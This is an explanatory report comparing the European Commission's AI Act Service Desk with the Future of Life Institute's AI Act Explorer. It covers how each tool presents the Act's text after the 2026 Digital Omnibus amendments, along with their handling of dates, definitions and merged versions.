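On 8 October 2025, the European Commission opened its AI Act Service Desk, an official site at a europa.eu address where people could read the Act article by article. The tool for doing this has the same name as FLI's, AI Act Explorer. The Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025) says users can browse the Act "in an intuitive way", a phrase FLI's landing page also uses. The site also had a questionnaire for finding out which duties apply to a company, and a form for sending questions to a team of experts. It opened in English, French and German, and the Commission promised all 24 official languages for early 2026.

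Article 62 of the Act calls for a "single information platform" of this kind, but it applied only from 2 August 2026, so the Commission was about ten months early. In January 2026, the law firm RPC's *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk* (2026) still described the platform as a beta version and noted that its tools do not replace legal advice.

### ZwillGen's test

The law firm ZwillGen tried out the site within a month. ZwillGen's *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025) calls the Commission's explorer "an incredibly useful access point" to the law. The firm liked the one-paragraph summaries at the top of articles, which help non-lawyers orient themselves before reading the full text. It found the list of relevant recitals under each article sufficient for most questions of interpretation.

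But ZwillGen also wrote that older tools with no tie to the EU did more. They attached recitals to single paragraphs, whereas the Commission grouped them at the bottom of the page. They also linked cross-references in the text, such as mentions of Annex III. Some showed the matching passage in their search results. The Commission's search returned only a list of pages, so users had to open each one to see if it was relevant.

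ZwillGen did not name these tools, but FLI's Explorer was probably among them, since it linked recitals to individual points of Article 5. If so, the review is the clearest explanation by a practitioner of what FLI's tool was good for. However, it compares the independent tools with the Commission's explorer, not with EUR-Lex, and ZwillGen still recommended the official tool.

ZwillGen was less satisfied with the Commission's questionnaire, in which users state whether they are a provider or a deployer and whether their product is a general-purpose model or a system. In the firm's experience, these are the questions clients most need help with.

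In a copy from October 2026, the European Commission's page for Article 53, on providers of general-purpose AI models, links to the Commission's guidelines on the subject. FLI's Article 5 page lacked this useful feature in September 2025.

The official summary of Article 53 is no more reliable than FLI's AI-generated summary of Article 5. It says providers must keep technical documentation and make it available both to the authorities and to companies that build on the model. The article requires two sets of documents. The first covers training and test results, and the AI Office can request it. The second is for companies that build on the model and must explain what the model can and cannot do. A provider that read only the summary might think it had to show its customers how it trained the model. The Commission warns just below the summary that its summaries are not legally binding.

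### The rebuilt Explorer

In the spring of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* announced a new version of the institute's own tool, available as a beta at a temporary address. By August, a banner on the old Explorer invited visitors to try it.

According to that banner, the Future of Life Institute had rebuilt the tool "from the ground up". The new version offered the official text in all 24 EU languages, so European readers no longer needed a machine translation, and they could view two languages side by side, as on EUR-Lex. Readers could also share a link to a single paragraph, while the old Explorer only had links to whole articles. A side panel, which FLI calls a "side peek", opened other items for reference, so the maker of the hiring software could keep Annex III open while reading Article 6.

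The new tool also included the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with Article 53. FLI promised a chatbot for questions about the law, but on 27 August the banner still listed it as "coming soon".

The newsletter that announced the beta opened with a report that talks between the Parliament and the member states on delaying parts of the Act had broken down, mainly because of disagreements about machinery and medical devices. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply that August, so for some weeks it was unclear whether the dates in any version of the text would hold.

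### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The institutions reached a deal on the amending law. The Council approved it on 29 June and the two presidents signed it on 8 July, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service dates the adoption to 29 May, which looks like a mistake. The EU published the law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force three days later.

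The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow did not exist yet. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first such standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

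Other changes made the law stricter. Article 5 now also prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026.

The Omnibus is difficult to read without the Act next to it. For example, the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes an instruction for Article 10 that reads, in full, "paragraph 5 is deleted". That paragraph had allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The legislators moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other providers and to deployers, but a reader learns this only from a different instruction three items earlier in the list.

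The legislators renumbered much of the Act in 2024 before adopting it, but in 2026 they kept the existing numbers and labelled new provisions with letters. A memo from 2025 that cites Article 6(2) or Article 53 therefore still points to the right place, though one that cites Article 10(5) does not.

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to use its platform to publish examples of how companies can meet their duty to support AI literacy among their staff. FLI can copy or link to these examples.

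### Who merged the texts, and when

The authentic law now consisted of two documents, the Act of 2024 and the list of changes to it. Private authors were the first to combine them. By 25 July, a day after publication, a website had a merged text and a redline marking every change. Its author, identified only as Michael, complains in *AI Act as amended by Omnibus* that the EU "takes ages, if ever" to produce merged versions.

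Law firms then published marked-up versions of the amended Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), last updated on 30 July, prints additions in green and deletions in red. Its footnotes cite the Omnibus recitals that explain the changes, which is helpful because the Act's 2024 recitals predate them. The file also contains what appear to be scanning errors, such as "Invalidation data set" for "validation data set" in Article 3(31). VdA also updated its user-friendly edition, highlighting new and amended provisions in green. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page by the vendor Holistic AI, instead lists 11 changes and gives the old position, the new one and the date for each.

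EUR-Lex's consolidated version was apparently available by early September, when EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* quoted from it, so the complaint about the EU's slowness was too pessimistic in this case. The Commission then used that version in its own explorer.

| Merged text | Online by (2026) | How it shows changes |
|---|---|---|
| Michael | 25 July | Separate redline |
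| Osborne Clarke | 30 July | Green for additions, red for deletions |
| EUR-Lex | Apparently early September | Tags for the act each passage came from |
| Future of Life Institute (rebuilt Explorer) | 2 October | No written labels on the Article 6 page |
| European Commission | 25 October | "NEW" and "AMENDED" |

The last two dates are when copies were stored, so FLI and the Commission may have switched earlier. The Commission's page for Article 6 still had the old wording on 30 May, before the amendment. Its separate *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* included the new dates by 25 August.

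FLI took at most ten weeks to merge the texts in the rebuilt Explorer, compared with 12 days for the Official Journal text in 2024. In the meantime it offered the Omnibus as a separate document. By 29 August the beta had moved to FLI's main address and contained the complete amending law, with a short introduction that correctly described the postponement and the new prohibitions. This was useful to people who knew the law had changed, but they had to apply the changes to the Act themselves unless the beta had already merged them.

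People who stayed on the old Explorer were worse off. On 27 August, a month after the amendment, its landing page still named the 2024 text, and the newest changelog entry was from July 2024. On another page, the Future of Life Institute still called the 2024 text final. The beta banner at the top of the landing page advertised languages and side panels but did not mention that the law had changed.

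The harm from an outdated text depended on the provision. Relying on the old dates, the maker of the hiring software would have believed that its duties had begun on 2 August 2026. It might have spent money earlier than necessary, but it would not have broken the law. A company with an image generator faced a greater risk, because it had only until 2 December to comply with the two new prohibitions, which the old text of Article 5 did not contain.

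### Article 6 in the rebuilt Explorer

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 6*, a page of the rebuilt tool, includes the three paragraphs that the Omnibus inserted, 1a to 1c, in the right place and with the right wording in a copy stored on 7 October 2026. These paragraphs narrow the rule that an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. A safety component is a part that protects people's health and safety or could endanger people or property if it fails.

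Under paragraph 1a, a system used only for purposes such as convenience or quality control is not a safety component. Paragraph 1b makes an exception for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. Under paragraph 1c, AI in a product is not high-risk under this rule if the product needs an outside safety assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference.

The wording of FLI's page does not identify the three paragraphs as new. FLI may have marked them with colour, which a plain-text copy would not preserve. The Commission's labels are explicit but show only where the text has changed, so readers need a redline such as Osborne Clarke's to see what the legislators deleted.

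FLI improved the dates. The old Explorer had a single date box for each article, which could not have worked for Article 6, because its paragraphs now apply from three different days. The new page gives both high-risk dates at the top and then adds a date to three of the paragraphs:

| Paragraph of Article 6 | Subject | Date on FLI's page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
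| 2 | Systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| 5 | Commission guidelines on the article | 2 August 2026 |

The maker of the hiring software can now find its date next to the sentence that makes its product high-risk. For the other paragraphs, readers have to work out which of the two dates at the top applies. Paragraph 3, which exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, has no date of its own, but it refers to Annex III, so paragraph 2's date applies.

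FLI copied the date for paragraph 5 correctly from the law. Article 113 excludes Article 6(5) from the postponement, so the general date applies to it. The date looks like a mistake because the legislators required the Commission to publish its guidelines by 2 February 2026, six months before the paragraph began to apply.

FLI still mislabels its dates of application, now as "Comes into force". The Commission's timeline contains the same error in its entry for 2 August 2026.

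### Definitions inside the text

The rebuilt Explorer attaches definitions to terms in the text. For example, the Article 6 page shows the definition of "deployer" and cites its source, Article 3(4), so readers don't have to look it up among the more than 60 definitions in Article 3. FLI also updated the definition of "safety component", which the Omnibus had changed.

Some of the definitions come from other laws. Article 3 defines "profiling" only by referring to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and FLI supplies the substance of the GDPR's definition. This matters for the hiring software because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. FLI also explains "fundamental rights", which Article 3 does not define, by listing some of the rights in the EU's Charter. That explanation is FLI's own summary, so a lawyer should not quote it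 as a definition from the Act.

FLI's software seems to add definitions by matching exact words. In Article 6, "AI system" has a definition wherever it occurs, but "AI systems" has none. On the page for Article 53, "general-purpose AI model" has a definition, but the opening words, "Providers of general-purpose AI models", have none because both terms are plural. Those words determine whom the article covers, so a newcomer would need definitions there most.

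Exact matching also produces errors. Under Article 6(4), a provider that considers its listed system not to be high-risk "shall be subject to" a duty to register it. FLI's page defines "subject" here using Article 3(58), as a person who takes part in testing an AI system in real-world conditions. In Article 6(4), the word is an adjective unrelated to testing.

The same definition appears in the explanation of "personal data", where it is attached to the word "subject" in "data subject". "Data subject" is the GDPR's term for the person the data are about, who need not have taken part in any test.

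A lawyer will notice the mistake and ignore it, but someone new to the law, for whom the definitions are most useful, might wonder whether registration has something to do with test participants. The error probably occurs on other pages too, since "subject to" is very common in legislation. FLI could avoid most cases by excluding that phrase and "data subject". The binding text of the article is intact, and readers can check any doubtful definition against Article 3.

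### Two dates that are both correct

The rebuilt Explorer's articles and recitals contain dates that seem to contradict each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 179*, stored on 2 October 2026, begins, "This Regulation should apply from 2 August 2026." According to the Article 6 page, the rules on high-risk systems apply from December 2027 and August 2028.

Both are right, because the recital gives the general date and Article 6 falls under an exception to it. The amended Article 113, which the Future of Life Institute also had online by 2 October, still states that the Act applies from 2 August 2026. The list of exceptions that follows postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, apart from Article 6(5). Other rules, including the transparency rules in Article 50, started to apply in August 2026.

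Even in 2024 the recital was an incomplete guide to the dates. It explains why some parts of the Act, such as the prohibitions, should apply early, but it does not mention that the rules for AI in regulated products were to apply a year later than most of the Act. The Omnibus delayed those rules further and also delayed a second group.

The legislators changed the exceptions in Article 113 but left Recital 179 as it was. That recital records their reasons in 2024, and they explained the delay in the recitals of the Omnibus. FLI was therefore right not to update the date, but its page for Recital 179 doesn't mention the later dates. Someone who arrives there from a search engine could conclude that every duty in the Act already applies. Readers who want the date for a particular duty would do better to start from the relevant article or from Article 113.
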